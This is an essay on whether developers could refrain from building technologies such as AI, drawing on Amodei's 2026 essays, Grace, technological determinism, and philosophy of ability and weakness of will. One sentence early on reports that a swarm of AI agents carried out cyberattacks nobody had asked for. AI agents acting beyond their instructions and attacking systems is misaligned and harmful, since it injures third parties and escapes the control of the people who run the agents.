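# Do developers have a choice about building a technology? Reasons, will and the history of technological restraint

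## What is the claim that developers always have a choice?

People who build dangerous technologies, from nuclear weapons to artificial intelligence (AI), have often said that nobody can stop what they are building. Their critics reply that technology is something people do, and that nothing forces an engineer, a company or a government to build, so whoever builds has chosen to. The dispute matters because developers who have a choice owe a reason for building a technology at all, whereas if it is coming regardless, people can decide only who builds it and how carefully.

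Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, returned to the question three times in 2026. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". A critique on the forum LessWrong, *on the adolescence of technology*, took this as Amodei affirming that he would race. By September, AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei now wrote, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, which he called "pacing" and distinguished from a halt. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still held that stopping or pausing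 was "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible.

A few days after the September essay, Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He argues that emerging technologies develop where there is money to be made, and that regulation changes where that is. The two men agree on a good deal, including the harm that a commercial race can do. They disagree about who should have the power to slow development, since Karpf does not trust the industry to police itself. Amodei's position in November is more puzzling. He held that his company could decide to stop, but that stopping was infeasible for the world. Both claims may be true, but only if "choice" refers to a different agent in each.

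### Restraint and inevitability

Technological restraint here means a deliberate decision not to develop, deploy or keep a technology that was feasible and that someone had an incentive to build. This excludes impossible technologies, such as perpetual motion machines, and ones that nobody wants. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, uses a narrower definition in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), where restraint means withholding a technology indefinitely and delay is something milder. The broader definition also includes a ten-year moratorium (an agreed temporary halt). Maas adds that in many historical cases of restraint, people at the time had thought the technology was inevitable. That is some reason to distrust the feeling of inevitability, though a fair test would also count the times when that feeling was right.

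The inevitability claim is that a technology will come into existence whatever anyone decides. This is stronger than a forecast. A forecast that AI companies will keep building because they want the revenue is consistent with their having a choice, since it predicts what they will choose. In practice, people mix the two claims. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that AI agents able to replace human workers entirely "will inevitably be created" because they would be immensely useful, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it. But a useful machine gets built only if people want it and act on that desire, so the paper's claim of inevitability depends on a prediction about other people's choices.

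### The argument in four steps

The case against inevitability comes mostly from essays, and the essayists tend to state it in a sentence or two. Laid out in full, it runs like this:

1. A technology exists only because many people perform many intentional acts: they design it, pay for it, make the parts and switch it on.
2. No law of nature compels any of those acts.
3. So the people who perform them could refrain.
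4. If they should refrain and do not, then either they have misjudged their reasons, or they have judged correctly and failed to act on the judgement.

The two possibilities in step 4 are a failure of reasons and a failure of will. In a failure of reasons, the developer wrongly believes that continuing is best or wrongly weighs the evidence for it. In a failure of will, the developer concludes that the work ought to stop but continues anyway.

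Step 4 is conditional, so the argument does not establish that anyone should stop building anything. A developer who thinks that the benefits outweigh the dangers can accept all four steps and deny that the condition holds, but can no longer claim that there was no alternative. Of the two adjectives Amodei used in November, the four steps put only "infeasible" in question. "Undesirable" is a judgement about reasons, which he supports by pointing to AI's benefits and to the danger of authoritarian states building it first.

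The journalist Garrison Lovely stated the idea behind step 1 most directly, in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025). He was responding to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who consciously paraphrased Robert Oppenheimer in 2019 when he said, "Technology happens because it is possible." Lovely answered that technology happens because people make it happen. The blogger Fernando Borretti stated step 2 most plainly in *On Inevitability* (2026), where he lists things that are inevitable, such as the sunrise and the motion of the planets, and denies that human action is one of them. Nate Sharpe, in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), calls technology "the product of human choices" but admits that his examples of past restraint are imperfect guides. The economic and military incentives for advanced AI may be far stronger than those for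 any technology governments have restricted before, and compliance may be far harder to check.

The best-known version is older than all of these. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued against colleagues in AI safety who dismissed slowing down as futile or extreme. Her central observation is that the world "barely pursues any" technologies. Some possible machines go unbuilt because they are worthless, but she thinks others have large economic value and still advance far more slowly than they could because of worries about safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear energy, geoengineering, human cloning and a good deal of medicine. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide.

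Grace offers her list as a set of guesses, and most of its entries are technologies that were slowed but are still in use somewhere. Technologies can also go unbuilt without anyone deciding against them, as penicillin did for eleven years. She notes that Alexander Fleming saw the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928 and that nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The delay is good evidence that economic demand drives development less strongly than people suppose, but it isn't evidence of restraint. We also can't learn much from a count of unbuilt technologies about the few that rich companies badly want.

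Grace replies that if an AI system would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else, it is as useless to them as a machine that spreads caviar on roads, and "there is not some deep economic force" pulling them to build it. On this view, accurate beliefs would be enough to stop them, without heroic self-denial. She concedes that they may be stubbornly wrong, or may care more about a chance of scientific success than about later harm.

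### Whose choice?

According to step 3, the people who build a technology could refrain from building it. This can mean that each of them could refrain individually, or that all of them could refrain together. Any violinist can stop playing in the middle of a concert, but the concert goes on unless enough of the others stop too. So it helps to ask both whether each agent could stop and what would happen if it did.

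An engineer can choose to stop working on a technology. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic because the two companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement. Both companies continued preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon could choose whether to take part in the work, but he had very little say in whether it continued. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, uses the economist Albert Hirschman's terms "exit" and "voice" to describe an employee's options, which are to leave or to stay and try to change the institution from inside. She observes that those who run the companies must decide instead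 whether to slow down.

A firm can also stop, and Amodei says that his would under certain conditions. It can take smaller steps alone too. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, without waiting for others to do the same. He left limits on the pace of progress to agreement among companies, with help from governments, and then among states. His reason, given in the January essay, is that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. If he is right, Anthropic is still free to stop, but stopping would do little to delay powerful AI.

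Governments have powers that no firm has. Lovely points out that they do not exist to maximise profit, and that they could order cloud computing providers to halt any large training run (the computation that produces a new model) that broke the rules. He suggests a threshold high enough to affect only developers who can spend more than $100 million on a single run. Amodei accepted in January that all the companies in democratic countries might slow down, by agreement or by decree, but he objected that authoritarian countries would keep going. Grace argues that if the United States would pass laws against dangerous AI and holds back only for fear of China, then China is in an excellent position to act, because it could propose that both countries slow down and expect the United States to agree.

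Humanity is the hardest case because it has no central body that makes its decisions. The claim that humanity could refrain means that some combination of choices by people and governments would leave the technology unbuilt. Such a combination surely exists, but there may not be anyone in a position to bring it about, and talk of what "we" can do tends to hide the difference. Grace complains that people who say "we" cannot slow AI usually mean the United States, or the few people who work on AI safety, and that a lack of good options for those groups does not show a lack of options for everyone. She guesses, while admitting she has little evidence, that persuading the ten most relevant heads of AI laboratories would be enough for a decent slowdown.

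Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, takes the opposite view in a passage that Grace quotes. He argues that humanity cannot just decide not to build it, because the chips are everywhere and the methods keep improving. He predicts that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. In his view, even if every powerful actor held back, that would only delay the deadline, unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide.

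### Inevitable by when?

Yudkowsky's objection concerns time as much as agents, and most claims of inevitability include no time frame. Borretti objects to the word "inevitable" on its own because it covers the entire future, in which nearly anything will happen. Human extinction is inevitable too, if only because of thermodynamics. A speaker can start with the claim that humans are unlikely to be the dominant intelligence a million years from now, which is hard to deny, and end by recommending that we build superintelligence today. Borretti compares this to reasoning that because I will die some day, I may as well die now.

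His remedy is to add a time limit, calling a technology "n-inevitable" if it is bound to arrive within n years. One might then hold that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in essentially every field, is 5-inevitable, and that superintelligence, which would far surpass people, is 10-inevitable. In the terms used above, a technology is n-inevitable when every course of action now open to people leads to its existence within n years. The claim weakens as n grows, because whatever is 5-inevitable is also 50-inevitable, but something 50-inevitable may not be 5-inevitable. The weakest version puts no limit on n and is compatible with a halt that lasts a century.

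The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", which Grace cites as a close relative of the inevitability claim, has this open-ended form. According to the conjecture, which gives no date, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. Lovely grants that nobody can rule out AGI over many millennia, but replies that it matters a great deal whether it arrives in five, 20 or 100 years.

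Even if a technology will be built some day, it does not follow that a developer should build it now. That conclusion needs another premise, perhaps that sooner is better, or that someone less careful will build it within the same few years. Either may be true, but each is a reason for building that can be tested against evidence, and a developer who relies on one is no longer arguing from inevitability.

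Even a short delay can be worth having. Grace suspects that people treat a temporary delay as if it were no delay at all. In an extra year, researchers can work on safety, relations between states can shift, and the public can change its mind, as it did very quickly in February 2020. By September, Amodei had come to a similar view, writing that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much about their dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

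Borretti argues that superintelligence is not 10-inevitable because so few people are involved. He counts two companies at the frontier, both in one city, spending hundreds of billions of dollars and hiring staff from each other. Only the United States and China are in the race. Nuclear weapons once looked much more likely to spread. Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them, and even North Korea managed to build one. Two is a narrow count, since Borretti himself names DeepMind among the places staff move between, but his point would hold with four or five companies. This concentration means that a few decisions would be enough to stop the work today, though those decisions may be hard to get, and more may be needed within ten years if costs fall as Yudkowsky expects. Borretti thinks the companies have little political power to resist regulation, but Amodei reported in January that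 even the simplest measures were struggling to pass because there was so much money in AI.

### Where the argument is contested

Hardly anyone denies step 1. Technological determinists hold that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. They can agree that inventions consist of human acts and still doubt that the particular people matter, since others would have done much the same at about the same time. Step 2 also has few open opponents. Lovely found some in effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement that argues that AGI's arrival follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Most people who call AI inevitable are thinking of money and rivalry.

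People disagree most sharply about whether "no law compels them" implies "they could refrain." They say a company "cannot" stop both when stopping is physically impossible and when the company would not survive it. When Amodei called a slowdown untenable, he meant that competitors and foreign governments would carry on. Whether that removes the choice or only makes stopping more damaging to the company depends on how the competition works.

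Another objection to step 4 is that its two diagnoses are not the only ones. Suppose several companies would each gladly slow down if the others did, and each correctly judges that slowing down alone would achieve nothing. None has misjudged its reasons or is weak-willed, yet a coordination failure leaves them with an outcome that all of them would trade for another. Borretti expects China and the West to avoid such a failure, because neither has an interest in destroying itself. In January, Amodei could see no way to enforce a bargain. A defender of step 4 might reply that the companies as a group did misjudge their reasons or lack the will. That reply works only if rivals who cannot rely on one another count as a single agent with its own judgment and will.

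## Does technology follow a path that nobody can change?

Technological determinists doubt that particular inventors matter much, and the telephone shows why. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephone designs within hours of each other. If Bell had given up, the telephone would probably have arrived at about the same time, and Gray would have been credited with it. Determinists think that much of the history of technology works this way, and that people can choose whether to take part in it but can't choose its direction.

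### The case for a fixed path

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, the telegraph and the law of conservation of energy. According to INSEAD Knowledge, critics complained that the list was imprecise about what makes two ideas the same. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had 261 examples, according to the writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike* (2025). Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* reports that surveys now cover hundreds of significant technologies, and that two or more teams came up with almost all of them at nearly the same time. Potter thinks this happens because the ideas are often fairly obvious. Once people understood electricity, many of them thought of using it to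 send signals or make light, and they all had the same materials to work with.

The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, took simultaneous invention as a sign that technologies come in a fixed order, in which a society must have the hand-mill before the steam-mill and electricity before nuclear power. He also saw signs of this order in how rarely technology leaps ahead, since nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700, and in how often scientists can predict its general direction decades ahead. He thought the order exists because a society can build only what its knowledge and skills allow. Hero of Alexandria made a small steam engine in antiquity, but an economical one needed large, accurate iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting a piston to a cylinder in the eighteenth century. Other industries must also be able to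 supply the parts and use the product, which takes capital that accumulates slowly.

This is a strong argument that some technologies have to come before the steam-mill, but it does not follow that the steam-mill has to come. Heilbroner limited the claim to societies interested in developing such machines, and he accepted that rewards affect where technology advances. Manufacturers in France and then England tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the method did not become established in either country for lack of government interest or demand. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

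The French sociologist Jacques Ellul went further in *The Technological Society* (1954). By "technique" he meant any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, including methods of administration and propaganda as well as machines. He thought technique drives its own growth. Each advance creates problems that require more technique and supplies some of the means to solve them, while thousands of people make small improvements without central direction. He concluded that technical progress within a civilisation is irreversible and tends to grow geometrically. People still appear to choose, but if they compare methods only by efficiency, they will all choose the same one.

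Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture does not depend on this picture of society. Bostrom conjectures that if research continues, people will eventually develop every important capability, so a collapse of civilisation or a permanent end to research would not disprove the conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom also described ways it could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult ever to reach, or people might continue research in general but never develop a particular technology that they could have developed. The second possibility is permanent technological restraint, so anyone who cites the conjecture as proof that restraint must fail has assumed the conclusion.

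Barnett and colleagues give the boldest recent version of this view, writing that the "tech tree" (the branching order in which inventions depend on earlier ones) "is discovered, not forged". They concede that people can delay a technology, but claim that nobody can permanently forgo one that offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. They point out that the computing power to train GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, became available around 2020 and that OpenAI trained it two years later. They also argue that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, currency, street grids and tax officials. But the match was far from complete. Mesoamericans put wheels on small figurines, yet archaeologists have found no carts there, probably because there were no large animals to pull them. Barnett and colleagues explain the ban on human cloning,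 an apparent exception, by saying that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

### What simultaneous invention shows

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers studies that measure how often discoveries are duplicated across a whole population of ideas, which a list of famous coincidences cannot show. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. Clancy estimates from this that the risk over a project's full life is about 2.5%. In structural biology, researchers submit nearly every finished protein model to a shared database, usually before publication, and more than one team had independently worked on 2.9% of the proteins. The figure for patents is much lower. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office issued 1,329 decisions in disputes over who invented something first, equivalent to about 0.02%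 of successful applications.

If the chance that someone else makes a given discovery is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does so in 20 years is between 54% and 67%. So most discoveries might not be made by anyone else in that time. Clancy finds that many more people pursue ideas that look important in advance. In the protein data, the most popular cluster drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. If the yearly chance is 10%, the chance that nobody makes the discovery in 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that major advances don't depend on particular discoverers, though minor ones do. This supports the determinist, since technologies that rich companies and governments badly want are among the ideas that look important in advance.

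Even so, Gray's filing is evidence only that the telephone did not depend on Bell. Both men could expect a fortune if they won the patent, and nobody was trying to stop either of them. Cases like theirs show what happens when one inventor drops out while everyone else keeps the same knowledge, money and permission. A society that tries not to build a technology changes the money and the permission for everyone at once.

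Collective restraint can work even when every single inventor is replaceable. Suppose that *n* teams are trying to build something, and that each has a probability *p* of succeeding in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nT*). With ten teams, a 5% chance each per year and a period of five years, that comes to 92%. If one team quits, the chance falls only to 90%, but if a law or an agreement leaves only one team at work, it falls to 23%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the fact that real teams learn from one another. A determinist can reply that, given fifty years, the one remaining team also has a 92% chance, and that better tools may raise its odds long before then.

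Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have focused on the problem. Knowledge is hard to take back, but governments and firms decide every year which problems to pay investigators to work on. Investigators can also be late to focus on a problem without any policy causing the delay. Potter recounts in another essay, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, that the scientific and technical basis for the maser, the forerunner of the laser, existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes put it together.

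Wars provide a rough test of how much institutions shape research. When the First World War divided the world's scientists, citations to papers from the other side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics moved further apart each year until the war ended. After the Cold War, an American mathematician learned that Soviet colleagues had done extensive work on the kind of problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Clancy is unsure how much such differences mattered for the most important results. These examples are also more about the direction of research than about whether a society can avoid a technology.

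### The bicycle and the missile

Ellul's argument depends on there being one most efficient method, which everyone who compares the options will pick. In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker challenged that assumption using the history of the bicycle. They argued that whether a bicycle worked well depended on who was judging it, and called this "interpretive flexibility". The penny-farthing of the 1870s, with its huge front wheel, appealed to athletic young men because it was fast and dangerous, but older men and women in long skirts saw a machine that threw its rider over the handlebars. Popular histories nevertheless treat each step from the penny-farthing to the modern design, with two equal wheels and a chain, as a plain improvement.

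So designers tried many things at once, including smaller front wheels, seats set further back, and tricycles. The air tyre did much to end the argument. John Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration, which was a particular nuisance on low-wheeled bicycles. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration and laughed at the fat tyres until riders using them began to win. The racers then wanted air tyres for speed, and the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle suited both them and cautious riders. Pinch and Bijker called the end of such a dispute "closure". They treated the safety bicycle as the result of a 19-year process that ended in 1898, rather than of a single moment of invention.

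The history of the bicycle is good evidence that a design can look inevitable once people have agreed what it is for. It is weaker evidence about whether people can choose not to build a technology, because none of these groups wanted a world without bicycles. A determinist could argue that some kind of cheap two-wheeler would have been built whatever the racers thought.

Donald MacKenzie, another sociologist, studied American nuclear missiles, which became steadily more accurate for decades. *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), which draws on interviews with the engineers and officials involved, describes how much work it took to sustain a trend that many observers considered the natural course of the technology. Air Force planners wanted high accuracy so that they could destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. Destroying cities required much less, and the Navy's early submarine missiles were less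 accurate. Airlines used the same kind of guidance, which tracks a vehicle's motion with gyroscopes and accelerometers. Once it was accurate enough to navigate an airliner, manufacturers competed on reliability and cost instead. Extreme accuracy came only where an organisation was prepared to pay for it, even though the physics was the same in both industries.

Langdon Winner, a political theorist who also opposed determinism, thought this sort of history helped scholars reconstruct choices people had already made, but he called its concepts "distinctly impotent" for matters that are still open. The historian G. Pascal Zachary revives the complaint in *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026). He observes that most scholars of technology now believe society shapes it, while nearly every influential American who talks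 about AI describes it as a force acting on society from outside.

### Momentum

Winner wrote in 1980 that "by far the greatest latitude of choice exists the very first time" anyone introduces a technique, and that equipment, investment and habit then fix the choice in place. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) retells one of his examples, a tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. The machine was expensive but made harvesting cheap for large farms, and some 32,000 jobs in the tomato industry disappeared. An organisation representing farm workers sued over the use of public money, and many people dismissed such critics as enemies of progress.

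The historian Thomas Hughes called this hardening "technological momentum" in an essay for Smith's *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), the collection that also reprinted Heilbroner's article. In his view, society shapes a young technological system more than the system shapes society, but the balance shifts as the system grows, acquires specialists, factories, investors and laws, and many people come to depend on it. Hughes had earlier studied the German chemical company BASF, which learned to combine gases with hydrogen under high pressure to make ammonia, an ingredient of fertiliser and explosives. After the First World War, its engineers looked for new uses for this rare skill and found them in methanol and then in petrol made from coal. By 1933, BASF's successor, IG Farben, had invested so much in synthetic petrol that it accepted a guaranteed market from the Nazi government.

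Developers can still stop a technology that has momentum, but stopping it gets harder as the momentum grows, so their choice is a matter of degree. People also know least about a technology's harms when it is easiest to change, a dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Amodei's view that a slowdown in 2023 would have taught researchers little about AI's dangers is an example of this dilemma. By the time researchers could learn more, much more money was at stake.

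Heilbroner reached a conclusion close to Hughes's. He thought determinism was a problem of a particular historical period, in which capitalism and science had released technical change while the means of controlling it were "still rudimentary". He expected it to remain a problem until the public had far more control than it did in 1967. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, makes a similar point against Barnett and colleagues. He accepts that humanity coordinates badly now, but says their argument leaves out the possibility that it could learn to do better, and that a civilisation that acted deliberately could choose which technologies to develop. Neither writer shows that such control will come in time for any given technology.

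### Two studies of how people talk about AI

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) examined decades of published predictions about AI and sorted the people who made them into two camps. "Transformationalists" expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics" doubt that it will, or that anyone can know. Members of each camp differ in how certain they claim to be. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, declared in 1983 that we would inevitably reach a technological "singularity", after which human life as we know it could not continue. Bostrom thinks a comparable transformation is likely, but only if current trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible.

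Fisher and Severini interpreted texts, without a survey or a statistical test, to find the assumptions that each side needs. They found that the two camps disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will keep accelerating. They argue that technical expertise cannot settle these questions. Past attempts to predict the distant future by fitting curves partly support them. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and expected progress to become practically vertical by 2025. Theodore Modis, a critic of such exponential forecasts, prefers curves that flatten out, and in 2005 he used one to predict that internet use would level off at around 72%. In the United States it has reached about 92%.

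Some of the sceptics' evidence now looks weaker. Fisher and Severini cite economists who found that research productivity was halving about every 13 years, and others who doubted that AI would keep improving itself. By September 2026, Amodei was describing AI that had begun to speed up its own development. This supports the transformationalists' forecasts, though a forecast can come true because people chose to bring it about.

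Leach studied six hearings on AI oversight held by a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach coded the statements by theme and identified three shared beliefs: that AI promises enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in the service of American values. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of calls for a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Leach concludes that senators adopted the industry's belief that AI is inevitable and so ruled out slowing it down.

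The quotations show senators and executives talking in the same way. It is harder to tell who persuaded whom, since Leach presents representative examples and does not trace how anyone's views changed. Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor in the first hearing, and Dally used it in the third. Blumenthal's gold rush is a prediction that people will chase money where there are no rules, and it supports writing rules as much as it supports giving up. Less than two months later, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for developers of advanced AI. The senators also heard from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prominent AI researchers who had signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause.

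Leach notices that industry representatives contradicted themselves by calling AI inevitable while warning that heavy regulation would hold it back. Both claims can be true only if AI is unstoppable worldwide but America could easily lose its lead, and Dally did ask senators to preserve that lead. But that argument is about foreign rivals and no longer depends on technology developing by its own logic.

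### Can the belief make itself true?

If legislators who could slow a technology don't try because they think it would be useless, the technology arrives on time and they appear to have been right. Fisher and Severini suspect that something like this is happening with AGI. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was, which gave each of them a reason to hurry. MacKenzie had made a related argument about missile accuracy, which kept improving partly because engineers and their funders expected it to and invested accordingly. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held partly for the same reason, since chipmakers used it as a timetable for their research. Futurists such as Vinge and Ray Kurzweil then treated the resulting trend as a model for technological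 progress in general.

Believing that a technology is inevitable can also make people feel less guilty about building it. Barnett and colleagues run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable". Cosmos Institute objects that they use inevitability to argue that people are not to blame for speeding up technologies with harmful effects.

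If expectations have any such influence, strict determinists have a problem, because a technology's arrival date then depends partly on what people believe about it. Nobody has measured the size of this influence. Neither study compares governments or companies that held the belief with similar ones that did not, and people may believe AI is coming simply because there is good evidence that it is. The belief also does not always fulfil itself, as Maas's cases of restraint show.

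## When people say they cannot stop, is it reasons or will that is missing?

A developer can reject determinism and still say "we can't stop." In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop the creation of superintelligence". The Independent covered the post under the headline *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop*, which is a stronger claim. The two claims are easy to confuse because people use "can't" both for what is impossible and for what is merely hard, expensive or unwelcome.

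Fanatical Futurist (2023) reproduces the post's reasons: the benefits of superintelligence would be tremendous, building it gets cheaper every year, more and more groups are trying, and it is "inherently part of the technological path we are on". Stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

### Four meanings of "we can't stop"

If a company head shortens all this to "we can't stop," he could mean that the company is physically unable to stop. The author of a computer virus can't stop it once it has reached machines he doesn't control. But a company training a model in a data centre can stop, because its staff can cancel the run. None of OpenAI's reasons, including the "technological path," affects whether staff can do that.

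He may mean instead that the company could stop, but that doing so would sacrifice too much revenue, drive too many staff to a rival, or forgo too many benefits. People say "I can't come tonight, I have to work" in this sense, and everyone understands that they are physically able to come. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, describes a vineyard whose grapes will rot unless they are picked, and the nearest team able to pick them is several countries away. She concludes that the harvest is feasible, though perhaps not worth the cost of the flights. A company head who can't stop in this sense has weighed the losses and made a choice, and critics can ask him to show how he weighed them.

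Most of OpenAI's reasons concern other people, and they fit a company head who says he cannot stop and means that his company can't stop the whole field unless others act. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (September 2026) named competition, the US government's reluctance and geopolitics as obstacles to the slowdown AI executives wanted. Like the rivals Amodei worries about, these obstacles leave a company free to slow its own work, though they may make doing so more expensive.

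Or he may believe that the company ought to stop and know how to do it, but be unable to bring himself to give the order. Company heads don't write this in blog posts, but it may still be common, since people often talk this way about quitting a habit, a feud or a job that has become their whole life.

### Ought implies can

Many philosophers accept a principle they trace to Kant, that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. On this principle, a company that is unable to stop has no duty to stop, so step 4 of the argument from choice, which concerns only developers who should refrain, does not apply to it. It therefore matters whether "I can't bring myself to" describes the kind of inability that removes a duty.

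Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, argued that being unwilling to do something does not make a person unable to do it. He was defending demanding theories of justice against the complaint that human beings are too selfish to live by them. By his definition, a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and did not give up. Ability therefore requires more than possibility. It is possible to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack on a single try, but nobody has the ability to do it. By the same definition, Joe can help his neighbour even if he certainly never will because he doesn't care about her, since he would succeed if he tried.

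Estlund then introduces Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the road because that is easier than taking it to the dump. Bill has no phobia or compulsion. He is deeply selfish, wishes he had more willpower, and can't bring himself to stop. Estlund thinks it would be silly for Bill to claim that this frees him from the duty to stop, and most readers will probably agree. Anyone else who makes the same plea must get the same answer, even if the whole human race makes it. A company head therefore does not excuse himself by saying that ambition drives everyone in his industry.

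Fear seems different from selfishness. Estlund considers someone who could save lives by crossing a glass bridge like the Grand Canyon Skywalk, 4,000 feet above the river, but is too frightened to step onto it. He thinks her fear may excuse her, so that others should blame her less, but that she still ought to cross. The excuse also depends on what else she can bring herself to do. If she would cross to save a cat but not a person, fear of heights doesn't fully explain her refusal. The same test works for companies. A company that postpones releases when its lawyers are worried is able to postpone them, even if it can't bring itself to do so when its safety staff are worried.

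This argument depends heavily on the case of Bill. Estlund distinguishes "can't will" from "can't do" partly because treating them as the same would excuse Bill, so anyone less sure that Bill has no excuse has less reason to accept the distinction. In a later reply to the philosopher David Wiens, Estlund granted that if people who can't bring themselves to act were thereby unable to act, there would be a strong case against the duty. Wiens, in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, points out that ordinary judgements about what is feasible take account of obstacles that keep people from trying.

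Southwood (2015), in *The Relevance of Human Nature*, accepts the verdict on Bill for the sake of argument but objects to the step from Bill to human nature. If nothing Bill could ever have done would have changed his habit, including enrolling in anti-dumping classes, it is no longer obvious that he acts wrongly. On this view, an inability to bring oneself to act may cancel a duty if the person never had a way to avoid that inability. Southwood expects such cases to be extremely rare, since even Scrooge changed. They should be rarer still among companies, because founders and investors largely shape a company's motives. If shareholders would now sack any chief executive who halted development, the present chief executive may have an excuse, but the company does not, because its founders could have chosen other shareholders or a different charter.

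Two other philosophers took some of these inabilities more seriously. Harry Frankfurt, in *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), discussed Martin Luther's declaration, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Luther could have spoken the words of a recantation, but Frankfurt thought he was unable to recant because he could not muster the will and did not want to be someone who could. Frankfurt called this "volitional necessity" and contrasted it with addiction, in which a desire overpowers the addict even though he would rather not have it. Bernard Williams described something similar as "practical necessity". A person deliberates, finds that he could not live with one of his options, and concludes "I can't" or "I must", learning something about his own character in the process.

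If they are right, "I can't bring myself to" sometimes describes a real limit. The phrase fits an engineer who can't go on building a weapon more naturally than a chief executive who can't stop, but Frankfurt's account allows for both. Someone who cares about a technology above all else may be as unable to abandon it as Luther was to recant. He may still be to blame, because this kind of necessity comes from what a person cares about, and Frankfurt did not think it made an act any less the person's own. A developer who says he can't stop for this reason is telling his critics what he values, and they can reply that he values the wrong thing.

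### Weakness of will in people and in boards

Philosophers have traditionally used "weakness of will" to mean acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgement about which option is better overall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, Socrates denied in Plato's *Protagoras* that this ever happens.

In *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970), Donald Davidson tried to explain how people can act against their own better judgement. He defined a weak-willed person as someone who intentionally does one thing while believing that he could do another and judging that, all things considered, the other would be better. People seem to want most what they judge best, and to do what they want most when they think they are free to, which would make such weakness impossible. Davidson answered by separating a judgement on the evidence ("given everything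 I have considered, stopping is better") from the plain judgement on which a person acts ("going on is better"). A rational person lets the first judgement settle what he does. Acting against it, as a weak-willed person does, is irrational but not self-contradictory. A company's directors might do this by accepting in full a risk report that recommends a halt, then voting to carry on.

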